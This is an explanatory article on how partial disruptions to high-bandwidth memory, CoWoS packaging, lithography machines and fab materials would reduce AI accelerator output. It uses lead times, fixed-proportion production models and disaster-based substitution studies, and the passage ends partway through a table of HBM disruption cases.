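# Partial supply shocks in AI compute forecasts: memory, packaging, lithography and materials

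## How an AI accelerator is made and where its parts come from

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. The package contains logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of memory, which supply them with data. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Nearly all of that supply passes through Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), most of whose plants are in Taiwan.

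That concentration matters to AI forecasters because many timeline models (quantitative models that estimate when AI will reach a stated capability) take growth in computing power as an input. The most obvious threat to that growth is the catastrophic fab scenario, in which an event such as a war or blockade removes most or all of Taiwan's advanced chip production. (A fab is a chip factory.) But accelerators also depend on Korean memory, Dutch machines, and purified chemicals and gases, and any of these supplies can fail while Taiwan's fabs keep running. A disruption that removes some of one input, or all of a minor one, is a partial shock. Do timeline models need to represent both kinds of disruption, or does a single term for catastrophe capture most of what matters? The answer depends on how accelerators are manufactured, starting with what goes into one and how long each part takes to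 get there.

### From blank wafer to server

Nvidia's B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, is a good example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's accelerator sales by unit in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia has recently started shipping the next generation, Rubin, according to Epoch AI, but the manufacturing steps come in the same order. The B300 has two logic dies that work as one processor and contain 208 billion transistors in total. Nvidia lists the chip's memory as 288 gigabytes.

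Nvidia manufactures none of this itself. The table gives the main suppliers, most of which Nvidia names in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

| Step or input | Main suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The first two are South Korean firms, Micron is American |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
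| Final assembly and servers | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron, Fabrinet | Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere, with a growing share in the US |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chemicals and gases | Many specialised firms | Several countries, Japan prominent among them |

A blank wafer is a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, which a materials firm slices from a crystal grown in a furnace. At TSMC it goes through hundreds of steps. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the main loop. The fab deposits a layer of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical (the photoresist) and shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material under them, washes off the remaining photoresist and starts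 on the next layer. Along the way it also implants other elements to change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface with a chemical slurry and repeatedly cleans the wafer. The fab then adds the metal wiring on top using much the same loop.

A finished logic wafer from TSMC holds dozens of accelerator dies, not all of which work. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced processes at 50% to 85%, and yields are lower for larger dies.

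The memory is made separately by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on their own wafers. To turn it into HBM, they stack the DRAM dies and connect them with through-silicon vias, vertical wires that run through the silicon. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, opened a B200 (the B300's predecessor) for its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) and found eight HBM stacks, all from SK Hynix, beside two logic dies, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

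The two routes meet at CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer that carries the wiring between them, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A designer short of CoWoS capacity therefore cannot just send its dies to an ordinary packaging house. Mistakes at this stage are also expensive, because when a package fails, the logic dies and memory inside it are scrapped too.

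The last steps are testing and assembly. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the accelerators into servers of eight or racks of 72, according to Tom's Hardware. Assembly has moved between locations far more than any earlier step. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan exported $72.2 billion of AI servers to the United States and Mexico exported more than $60.4 billion, with Mexico ahead for the first time in May, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Much of the Mexican output comes from plants that work for Taiwanese equipment makers. A stoppage at one assembly site would disrupt supply, but the large assemblers have other sites they could use. TSMC is much less able to shift production because its main base is still Taiwan, although it is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

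### How long each part takes to reach a shipment

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before shipment. HBM must be available when packaging begins, so it also has to be made at least 8 weeks before the accelerator ships.

The logic figure is less certain than the others. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the same data gives 12 weeks, and the *Methodology* gives 10, with a range of 8 to 14. The figures probably differ partly because they are counted from different points in production. The 10-week figure is counted from a completed wafer, which fits Epoch AI's other estimates of 1 to 4 weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, then about 8 weeks for packaging, final assembly and test. By those estimates, a wafer would still be in the fab 16 weeks before shipment.

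Epoch AI uses these lags to match chip sales to the quarter that supplied the parts, so they are typical durations, not measurements of individual chips. Still, they show roughly how long a stoppage would take to affect shipments. If no new chips could enter packaging, accelerators already in the line would keep shipping for about 8 weeks, then stop. If TSMC stopped finishing logic wafers instead, shipments would stop after about 10 weeks. A fault at the first of the hundreds of steps in making a wafer would take even longer to affect them. The same delays apply after a repair, so shipments would not resume as soon as a fab restarts.

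Buffer stock, meaning inventory that keeps production going while an input is cut, lengthens the grace period, though perhaps not by much. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to data-centre GPUs and assumes, as its central case, that half of the raw materials in that portion were HBM. That comes to about $1.4 billion of memory. Nvidia was by then using more than $8 billion of HBM a quarter, on Epoch AI's estimates, so that stock would have lasted about two weeks. This estimate is rough because it relies on assumptions about a balance sheet, and it excludes any stock the memory makers and TSMC held.

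### The machines and materials behind the fabs

Lithography machines print every patterned layer on a logic wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and are made only by ASML. Coarser layers need only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths. Memory makers also depend on ASML. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for EUV machines for SK Hynix to get more HBM. A long interruption at ASML would therefore affect the supply of both the logic and the memory in an accelerator.

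The other input is the many substances the fab uses in the loop described above, including photoresists, etching gases, dopants, slurries and cleaning chemicals. Nvidia buys some materials directly, chiefly memory and substrates, but states in its *2026 Annual Report* that its suppliers buy most of the raw materials in its products. TSMC, the memory makers and the gas companies therefore hold most of whatever purified gas is in stock. A chip designer has limited means of building its own reserve.

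Each wafer uses up some gas and photoresist, so if deliveries of either stop, the fab runs down its stock and then stops production, within weeks if the stock is thin and there is no substitute. Lithography machines stay in use from one wafer to the next. If ASML delivered none for a year, fabs would keep printing wafers with the machines they already had, but some expansions would be delayed or never happen.

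The distinction between machines and consumables is not entirely sharp. Machines need spare parts and servicing, which behave more like consumables. For a packaging line, HBM is as much a consumable as any gas, because every accelerator uses a new set of stacks.

### Output and installed compute

Timeline models depend on how much computing power AI developers can use, which differs from how much factories produce. Accelerator output is a flow, the new capacity made in a quarter or a year, while installed compute is the stock of all capacity in operation at a given time. Both are usually measured in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's 2022 H100. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). As an example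 of flow, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

(Counts like these track chips sold, which is close to installed compute but not identical. Some chips wait for electricity. Others wait for a buyer: Nvidia was reportedly holding about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers.)

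A supply shock cuts the output of new chips, and it affects installed compute only through that lost output. Suppose, for illustration, that new capacity doubles every nine months, about the recent pace, and that no chips are retired. The latest quarter's output is then about a fifth of everything ever shipped. If a failed consumable wiped out half of one quarter's output, installed compute would end that quarter about 10% below its expected level. If output then returned immediately to its old path but manufacturers never made up the lost chips, the gap would shrink to about 4% a year later, because installed compute would have grown so much.

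In a second case, suppose a halt in machine deliveries held output flat for a year. No chips already in production would be lost, and hardly anyone would notice in the first quarter. After four quarters, installed compute would be about 28% below its expected level. This case is deliberately extreme, since it ignores the part of compute growth that comes from better chip designs, which need no extra machines, and the chance that AI firms could outbid phone makers for existing logic wafers. Still, it shows why shocks shouldn't be ranked by how dramatic they look in the first month.

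The catastrophic fab scenario would remove logic wafers and CoWoS packaging together, so spare capacity in one could not make up for the loss of the other. Output of new accelerators would fall to a small fraction of its former level for as long as the loss lasted, but accelerators already running elsewhere would keep running. A shock is classed as partial or catastrophic by its outcome rather than its cause, so a gas shortage that lasted long enough to shut most of TSMC's advanced fabs would count as catastrophic, like the war and the blockade.

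One reason timeline models might not need a separate term for partial shocks is that the growth they extrapolate took place during shortages. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM took its place later in 2025, so a trend fitted to those years already reflects some scarcity. However, supply in those years was growing quickly, but not fast enough to meet demand. Whether the trend also covers a shrinking supply depends on how much a shortfall in each input would reduce output.

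## How a missing component reduces accelerator output

Losing 10% of one input can cost a tenth of a quarter's accelerators, or none at all. An accelerator has a fixed parts list, and extra logic dies don't make up for missing memory, so the input that runs out first determines how many chips a manufacturer can finish. As a formula:

accelerator output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

Here S is the supply of an input over some period, and a is the amount one accelerator needs, including factory waste. Each ratio S/a is the number of accelerators that could be made if every other input were plentiful. The input with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint, and the others have slack. Economists call this fixed proportions, or a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief.

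### A worked example

In this invented example, one quarter's supply includes enough logic wafers for 130 accelerators, enough packaging for 115 and enough HBM for 100, so output is 100. A 10% cut in packaging leaves enough for 103.5 accelerators, so output stays at 100. A 30% cut in HBM reduces output to 70. The table shows output when one input is cut and the others stay the same.

| Input cut | 10% cut | 30% cut | 50% cut |
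|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (enough for 130) | 100 | 91 | 65 |
| Packaging (enough for 115) | 100 | 80.5 | 57.5 |
| HBM (enough for 100) | 90 | 70 | 50 |

In this example, packaging has 13% slack and logic has 23%, so losses reduce accelerator output only beyond those points. HBM has no slack, so any loss reduces output. A timeline model that recorded only "chip inputs fell by 10%" therefore couldn't distinguish a 10% fall in output from no fall at all. Slack also limits the benefit of expansion, since TSMC could double its packaging lines without increasing accelerator output until the memory makers caught up.

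If the accelerator maker also starts with a buffer stock of two weeks' normal HBM use, about what the earlier estimate gave for Nvidia, it has enough for about 15 accelerators, since a quarter has 13 weeks. The 30% cut then leaves first-quarter output at about 85 instead of 70, but the stock is gone by the second quarter and output falls to 70. A stock lasts longer in a partial shock than in a complete stoppage because it only has to replace the missing deliveries. With 30% of deliveries missing, two weeks of stock supports full production for nearly seven weeks, compared with two weeks if all deliveries stopped.

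Those figures count accelerators entering packaging. The packaging line slows in week seven and, because of the eight-week lag, shipments slow in about week 15. First-quarter shipments would look normal and second-quarter shipments would drop to about 74, so sales figures would show the shock a quarter late.

Stocks of finished chips can supply customers a little longer. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods at cost in January 2026, including about $2.45 billion of H200s that Epoch AI treats as stranded. The rest equals four to six weeks of Nvidia's component spending in late 2025, depending on how much of that stock was GPUs. But most of those chips were probably already on their way to buyers rather than held in reserve.

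Whether lost output can be recovered after the repair depends on which input failed. Suppose packaging loses 30% of its capacity for one quarter while the memory makers keep producing. Output falls by 19.5 accelerators, and the HBM for those accelerators piles up. When packaging recovers, it can run at its full capacity of 115 the next quarter and finish the backlog the quarter after, so the accelerators are only delayed. After a 30% cut in HBM, the 30 lost accelerators can't be made up unless someone expands HBM capacity beyond what was already planned, because the memory makers were already producing all they could.

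A problem with one input can also waste another. When a package fails, its HBM is lost too, so a drop in packaging yield raises the amount of HBM needed for each good accelerator. If packaging yield in the example fell from 95% to 85%, output would fall from 100 to about 89, even though packaging had spare capacity. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in 2024. CoWoS-L, the variant TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, started with lower yields than the older CoWoS-S, and TSMC needed a mask change to fix the problem.

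### Estimating which input binds

Companies publish few of the numbers that the formula needs, so Epoch AI estimates them. On the demand side it starts with the number of chips each designer sold, which it infers largely from revenue. It adds chips still in inventory and chips that export controls made unsellable. It then multiplies each type of chip by a bill of materials, meaning the amount of each input that the chip contains, and corrects for yield. For logic, the sum is:

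logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

On the supply side, Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers TSMC sells on each process by dividing revenue from that process by an estimated price per wafer, around $20,000 for 3 nm. It also assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. It estimates the dollar size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For CoWoS, it interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end capacity figures.

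Nearly every number in that chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with values picked at random from those ranges. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on the guesses. The explorer runs the calculation 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

By this method, Epoch AI first estimated that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The four could therefore buy very little more packaging or memory from other users, but plenty more logic. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than all four together. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer constraint". Although the factories were busy, an AI firm could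 outbid a maker of phone chips for wafers without waiting for a new fab.

The later explorer gives a lower figure for CoWoS, roughly 80% to 85%, and the difference is mostly due to timing. By its quarterly estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded faster than their demand grew, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year, for a 2025 average of about 87%. The rest of the gap is probably due to the accounting method. Epoch AI's first estimate compared the chips sold in 2025 with packaging capacity from about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had less of it. The explorer instead shifts demand back in time and compares it with capacity in the same quarter.

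By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM rose from around two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, as memory-heavy chips became dominant.

These shares are better read as upper limits on slack. If all the unattributed supply had been free in late 2025, accelerator makers could have lost up to 16% of packaging capacity without losing output, slightly more than the invented margin, but only about 3% of HBM. Epoch AI warns, however, that the unattributed part also includes other customers' chips, stock that suppliers hold, and errors in the estimates. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of HBM had no identified buyer, but much of it was probably not slack because it was going to Chinese firms stockpiling before American export controls.

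Spare capacity can also be of the wrong kind. Unused CoWoS-S stock reportedly built up in mid-2025 while the supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. The formula works only if each input is defined narrowly enough that its units are interchangeable.

The annual shares seem fairly reliable. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69%, against 68% from the market research firm TrendForce, and its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 is within 3% of JP Morgan's. These comparisons aren't fully independent, since analysts draw on some of the same disclosures. The quarterly shares are less reliable, particularly the 97% for HBM, which depends on assumptions about what Nvidia held in inventory at the end of the year. The ranking of the inputs looks much more reliable than the exact differences between their shares.

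### What natural disasters show about substitution

Fixed proportions are an assumption, and firms facing a shortage can sometimes find substitutes. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily producers can replace one input with another. At zero, they cannot substitute at all. At higher values, they can use more of one input to make up for having less of another. Many economic models assume a value of one or more.

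Measuring how much a missing component reduces output is hard, because firms usually choose their inputs and output together. A sudden disaster at a supplier avoids this problem. After the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, factories elsewhere lost Japanese parts for reasons unrelated to their own plans. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) uses American customs records to follow the US subsidiaries of Japanese multinationals month by month. These subsidiaries bought 70% of their imported parts and materials from Japan, compared with 3.5% for a comparison group of other multinationals of similar size and industry.

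Imports by the Japanese subsidiaries collapsed, and their output fell by about the same percentage with almost no delay. The economists lacked monthly production figures for most of the firms, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. By that measure, output in May was 53% below its earlier level. Production data, available for carmakers, showed a similar drop of 59%. The recovery took about six months.

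These firms made no significant change to their American workforce even though their output fell, which suggests that the parts were hard to replace. The one-for-one fall in output doesn't prove rigidity by itself, because a firm that could easily have switched suppliers might still choose to shrink, laying off workers and cancelling its other orders in proportion.

The economists then fitted a production function to 550 firms. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity between Japanese materials and other materials was 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. The elasticity between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and equipment was 0.03, but its confidence interval extends up to 0.67. Firms without a Japanese parent could switch materials more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62.

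What would such numbers mean for accelerators? The standard formula holds all the other inputs fixed:

output after the cut ÷ output before = [(1 − s) + s × q^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In the formula, s is the input's share of costs, q is the fraction of the input that remains, and σ is the elasticity. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about 60% of spending on accelerator components in 2025. The table applies the formula to a 30% cut in an input with that share and to the same cut in an input with a 1% share. It is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated these elasticities for HBM.

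| Elasticity | Fall in output, input with 60% of costs | Fall in output, input with 1% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.03 | 29% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.4% |

The minimum rule is a decent approximation for HBM, even if it is somewhat wrong. The effect of cutting the supply of a cheap input, such as a gas or a cleaning chemical, depends almost entirely on how close the elasticity of substitution is to zero. Accelerator output could fall by almost the same percentage as the input, or by too little to notice.

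*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) provides the best evidence on cheap inputs. It compares the sales of listed American firms from 1978 to 2013 that had suppliers in a county hit by a major natural disaster with the sales of those that did not. The suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, but the customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, usually a few quarters after the disaster.

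The suppliers' sales growth had fallen by about three to five percentage points. If a supplier's effect depended only on its share of customers' costs, a supplier that small should have reduced its customers' growth by about a tenth of a point. If customers had to use their inputs in fixed proportions, their growth would have fallen by about as much as the suppliers'. The actual effect was much closer to the fixed-proportions prediction, although the comparison is rough because the study located firms by their headquarters, which may be far from their factories.

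The effect appeared only when the supplier made something specific. Barrot and Sauvagnat used three measures of specificity: whether the supplier sold differentiated goods, how much it spent on research, and how many patents it had. When a disaster hit a supplier of generic goods, customers' sales growth didn't fall significantly. HBM, CoWoS and EUV machines are among the most specific industrial products. Purified gases are harder to classify. Neon is generic, but a chipmaker has to requalify its process before it can rely on neon from a new plant. In a column for VoxEU, the same economists suggest that the result extends to strikes, and to specific inputs that one division of a firm makes for another. The second case would cover TSMC, which makes the logic dies and packages them.

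The study also found that, on average, sales did not rise above their usual level after the disaster, so customers appear to have lost the sales instead of delaying them. That counts against the part of the worked example in which packaging catches up after a repair. But buyers of scarce accelerators have fewer alternative suppliers than customers of the average American firm, so they may wait, and more of the lost output could be recovered.

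A third study, *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020), suggests that firms are more adaptable. It traced the effects of the same 2011 earthquake using records covering about half of all firms in Japan, and compared firms one or more steps away from the disaster area in the supply chain with similar firms at least five steps away. Direct customers of the stricken firms grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly over the following year, and customers of those customers 2.8 points more slowly. Direct suppliers of the stricken firms grew 3.1 points more slowly.

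Shortages clearly spread, but when Carvalho and colleagues fitted their model, they found that different intermediate inputs were weak substitutes, with an elasticity a little above one. Boehm and colleagues had found strong complements. An earlier version of the Japanese study, as Carvalho and colleagues summarise it, found that firms with partners in the stricken area tended to start trading with new ones, which may help explain the difference. The Japanese study's annual sales figures capture much of that search for new partners, and its sample includes every kind of business, many of which buy things that several nearby firms can supply. Boehm and colleagues' American study followed specialised parts, mostly shipped within a single company, over a few months.

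Accelerators seem closer to the American case. A designer can't replace TSMC within a year, and even a new HBM supplier has to get through qualification. The numbers may not carry over to accelerators, because small samples and confidentiality rules prevented Boehm and colleagues from estimating most industries separately. They could separate vehicle makers from everyone else, and the elasticity between materials was low for the Japanese subsidiaries in both groups, at 0.31 for vehicles and 0.09 for the rest.

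### Changing the parts list

The minimum rule assumes that the accelerator's design is fixed, but designers can change it. In theory, the easiest change is to use less memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. Suppose the 100 accelerators in the worked example are B300s. After the 30% cut, there is enough memory for 70 B300s or 105 B200s. If the two chips need about the same amount of logic and packaging, there would be enough of those for the B200s too, and a designer that could switch all its production to B200s would lose no units.

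However, customers would still receive 30% less memory in total. This matters most for running large models, which have to fit in memory along with the data for every user they are serving. The switch also works only for some kinds of shortage. The B200 and B300 both carry eight HBM stacks, and the B200's are shorter, so they use fewer DRAM dies. That helps if dies are scarce, but if the bottleneck is in assembling or testing the stacks, 30% fewer stacks still means 30% fewer accelerators. Designers have also lately been adding memory with each generation because customers want it.

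When the shortage is in logic, chip designers can also fall back on products made on older process nodes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm, as Rubin will. If a fault affected only the 3 nm lines, Nvidia could keep making Blackwell for longer. It couldn't make Rubin on the 5 nm lines, because engineers design a chip for a particular process and would have to redo much of the work to move it. The substitute would therefore be an older product. The number of chips might hold steady while the computing power per chip fell, so the loss would be visible only if output were counted in H100-equivalents.

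Output can also shift between designers. Hopper chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators use CoWoS-S, so an outage confined to CoWoS-L would reduce Blackwell output without affecting packaging for the others. Blackwell's unused HBM could in principle go into more TPUs, so world output would fall by less than Nvidia's. But Google would need extra logic dies, which TSMC would have had to start well in advance. The memory would also have to be compatible with the TPU, and cloud customers would need software that runs on TPUs.

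All these changes take time, which the elasticities leave out. Boehm and colleagues tie their estimates to short shocks, during which a firm keeps its existing suppliers, and note that firms respond more when a change is permanent. If a designer already has a lower-memory chip in production, it might shift its mix toward that chip within a quarter or two, though the dies already in the fab would limit the shift. Moving a design to another process takes far longer. A three-month outage would probably be over before either change had much effect, so the minimum rule should fit it well. Over a two-year shortage, the rule would overstate the loss, perhaps by a lot if designers cut the memory in each chip.

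## High-bandwidth memory and the Korean plants

High-bandwidth memory was the input in tightest supply at the end of 2025, and two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, make about four-fifths of it. A large loss of Korean memory output would therefore reduce accelerator output almost one for one. How soon that would happen and how hard the memory would be to replace depend on how the manufacturers build and test it.

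### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

A memory maker prints and etches DRAM wafers in much the same repeated cycle as a logic fab, using EUV machines for some layers. For HBM, it also makes thousands of narrow holes in each die and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and the copper shows through. After adding tiny solder bumps, it tests the dies and cuts them apart.

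Machines then stack eight, 12 or sometimes 16 of these dies, join the bumps and fill the gaps with resin. The base die, at the bottom, passes data between the DRAM and the accelerator. The maker tests the finished stack at full speed and at high temperature before shipping it for packaging.

The whole sequence takes about half a year, so how soon a shock reduces deliveries depends on which step fails. If a stacking line stops, deliveries fall within days. If a fab stops starting new wafers but finishes those in progress, customers might keep receiving stacks at the normal rate for months. Packaging and final assembly add about eight weeks, so accelerator shipments might not fall until seven or eight months after the fab stops starting wafers.

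HBM also needs far more silicon than ordinary DRAM. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, takes about three times the wafer area per bit of DDR5, the standard server memory. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4, the next generation, and industry estimates run to about four. One reason is that the vias and the very wide data connection take up room on the die that could have held memory cells. Another is that one bad bond can ruin a whole stack, so the losses multiply:

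share of stacks that work = pⁿ

Here p is the chance that one bond succeeds and n is the number of dies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an HBM die is 1.7 times as large per bit as a DDR5 die, that 80% of HBM dies work compared with 90% for DDR5, and that each bond succeeds 97% of the time. Then 69% of 12-die stacks work, and HBM needs about 2.8 times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. With 16 dies it needs about 3.1 times as much, so taller stacks use more DRAM wafer capacity per bit.

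### Why each stack needs the designer's approval

A memory maker can sell spare HBM only to accelerator designers that have qualified it. Qualifying a stack means running it beside the designer's own logic die, checking its speed, heat and error rate, and confirming that it survives packaging. Designers repeat this for each supplier and each new version, because two stacks can meet the same industry standard and still behave differently.

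Qualification can delay supply even when every factory is running. In January, Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) reported that SK hynix's HBM4 had reached Nvidia's final validation stage without major problems. By June, TrendForce was reporting that SK hynix had trouble aligning the memory's data signals and that customers had delayed their approval. According to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), volume production slipped to the third quarter and SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM.

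It is hard to tell how many fewer accelerators were built because of the memory shortfall. Nvidia was also changing the production schedule of Rubin, the accelerator that uses HBM4, so there may not have been enough Rubin chips to use all of the missing memory.

Samsung struggled through much of 2024 and 2025 to get its HBM3E past Nvidia's tests, then passed the final HBM4 tests at both Nvidia and AMD in January 2026. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all three memory makers had qualified for HBM4 (김, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*). This makes Nvidia's supply more resilient, because if one supplier fails, Nvidia can buy HBM4 from the other two without new tests, provided they have any left to sell.

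### Korean firms, Korean soil and Taiwan

SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung then overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion, though it inferred both numbers from Korean export statistics. Nomura, another bank, still puts SK hynix's share at nearly half, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*.

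The two firms' combined share has been much steadier. It was 79% in each of the four quarters to March 2026, then rose to 82% or 83%. UBS forecasts 80% for 2027, measured in bits rather than revenue. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident about what share of HBM comes from Korean firms, but the loss from a shock to either firm is likely to change from quarter to quarter.

Almost all of SK hynix's and Samsung's HBM still comes from Korea, though both firms also have factories in China. SK hynix makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung makes flash memory, which is used for long-term storage, in Xi'an.

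| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| DRAM for HBM | Icheon and Cheongju, Korea | Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, Korea | Taiwan and Japan |
| Stacking | Korea | South Chungcheong province, Korea | Mostly Taiwan |
| HBM4 base die | TSMC | Samsung's own foundry | Micron |
| Next additions | M15X fab in Cheongju at full capacity by end of 2026, first phase at Yongin in 2027 | Fifth Pyeongtaek fab, planned for 2028 | Singapore packaging in first half of 2027, new Taiwanese plant in mid-2027 |

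SK hynix plans to open its first foreign HBM site, a packaging plant in Indiana, around 2028. Until then, a fire at its Wuxi plant in China would hurt the company without directly affecting HBM supply, while a closure of Korean airspace would delay four-fifths of the world's HBM.

Micron is an alternative to the Korean suppliers, but it depends on Taiwan, where it has large DRAM fabs and has done most of its HBM stacking. After an earthquake off Hualien in April 2024, Micron warned that it might lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's DRAM supply. The new Singapore plant will reduce this dependence, but the plant due in mid-2027 is in Miaoli, in northern Taiwan.

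SK hynix also relies on Taiwan because TSMC makes its HBM4 base dies. Samsung makes its own on a 4 nm process, and Micron makes its own for HBM4 but has chosen TSMC for the next version, HBM4E. These ties would hardly matter in the catastrophic fab scenario, since the logic dies and packaging would already be gone. But a smaller accident in Taiwan that spared the advanced logic lines could still cut the supply of HBM from Korea if it stopped the older TSMC process that makes SK hynix's base dies.

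### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

HBM became scarce first, and ordinary memory followed. In October 2025, SK hynix said its HBM, other DRAM and flash memory were "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung had sold its entire 2026 production of HBM4 by May 2026.

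A year later, SK hynix called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*. This includes purchases still under discussion. The company has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers for a little over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (SK hynix, 2026), so it could legally redirect much of the rest in an emergency. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

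*D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* (조) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bits shipped rose only about 4%. The average price per bit was therefore about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Factories may have expanded more than the 4% suggests, because each wafer they moved to HBM yields only about a third as many bits as a wafer of conventional DRAM. Still, a supply shock in late 2026 would have hit a market in which a large price rise had led to little extra memory.

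HBM also became a larger part of the cost of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component spending at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, though the later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in component prices all push it the same way. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending between 2024 and 2025. At the 63% share, doubling the price of HBM would raise component costs by about 63%. Designers could afford this because accelerators sell for several times what their components cost, so a shortage of HBM is more likely to reduce their output than a higher price.

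A memory fab takes several years to bring into operation and costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. SK hynix expects Yongin to enter full-scale operation in 2027, but Counterpoint Research doesn't expect large new fabs to start until 2028. The dates may differ partly because the two define a start differently, since a fab can open long before its output is large enough to matter.

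### What different disruptions would cost

The table below applies the minimum rule to seven cases. Losses are in weeks of normal world accelerator output, so 13 weeks is a full quarter's output. HBM is the binding constraint in every case, and suppliers' revenue shares stand in for their shares of usable stacks. The last column assumes that all designers hold two weeks of HBM, roughly what Nvidia seems to have held in January 2026.

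| Case | Share of world HBM lost | Duration | Weeks of accelerator output lost, no stock | With two weeks' stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung strike slows memory lines by 5% | 1.7% | 18 days | Under 0.1 | 0 |
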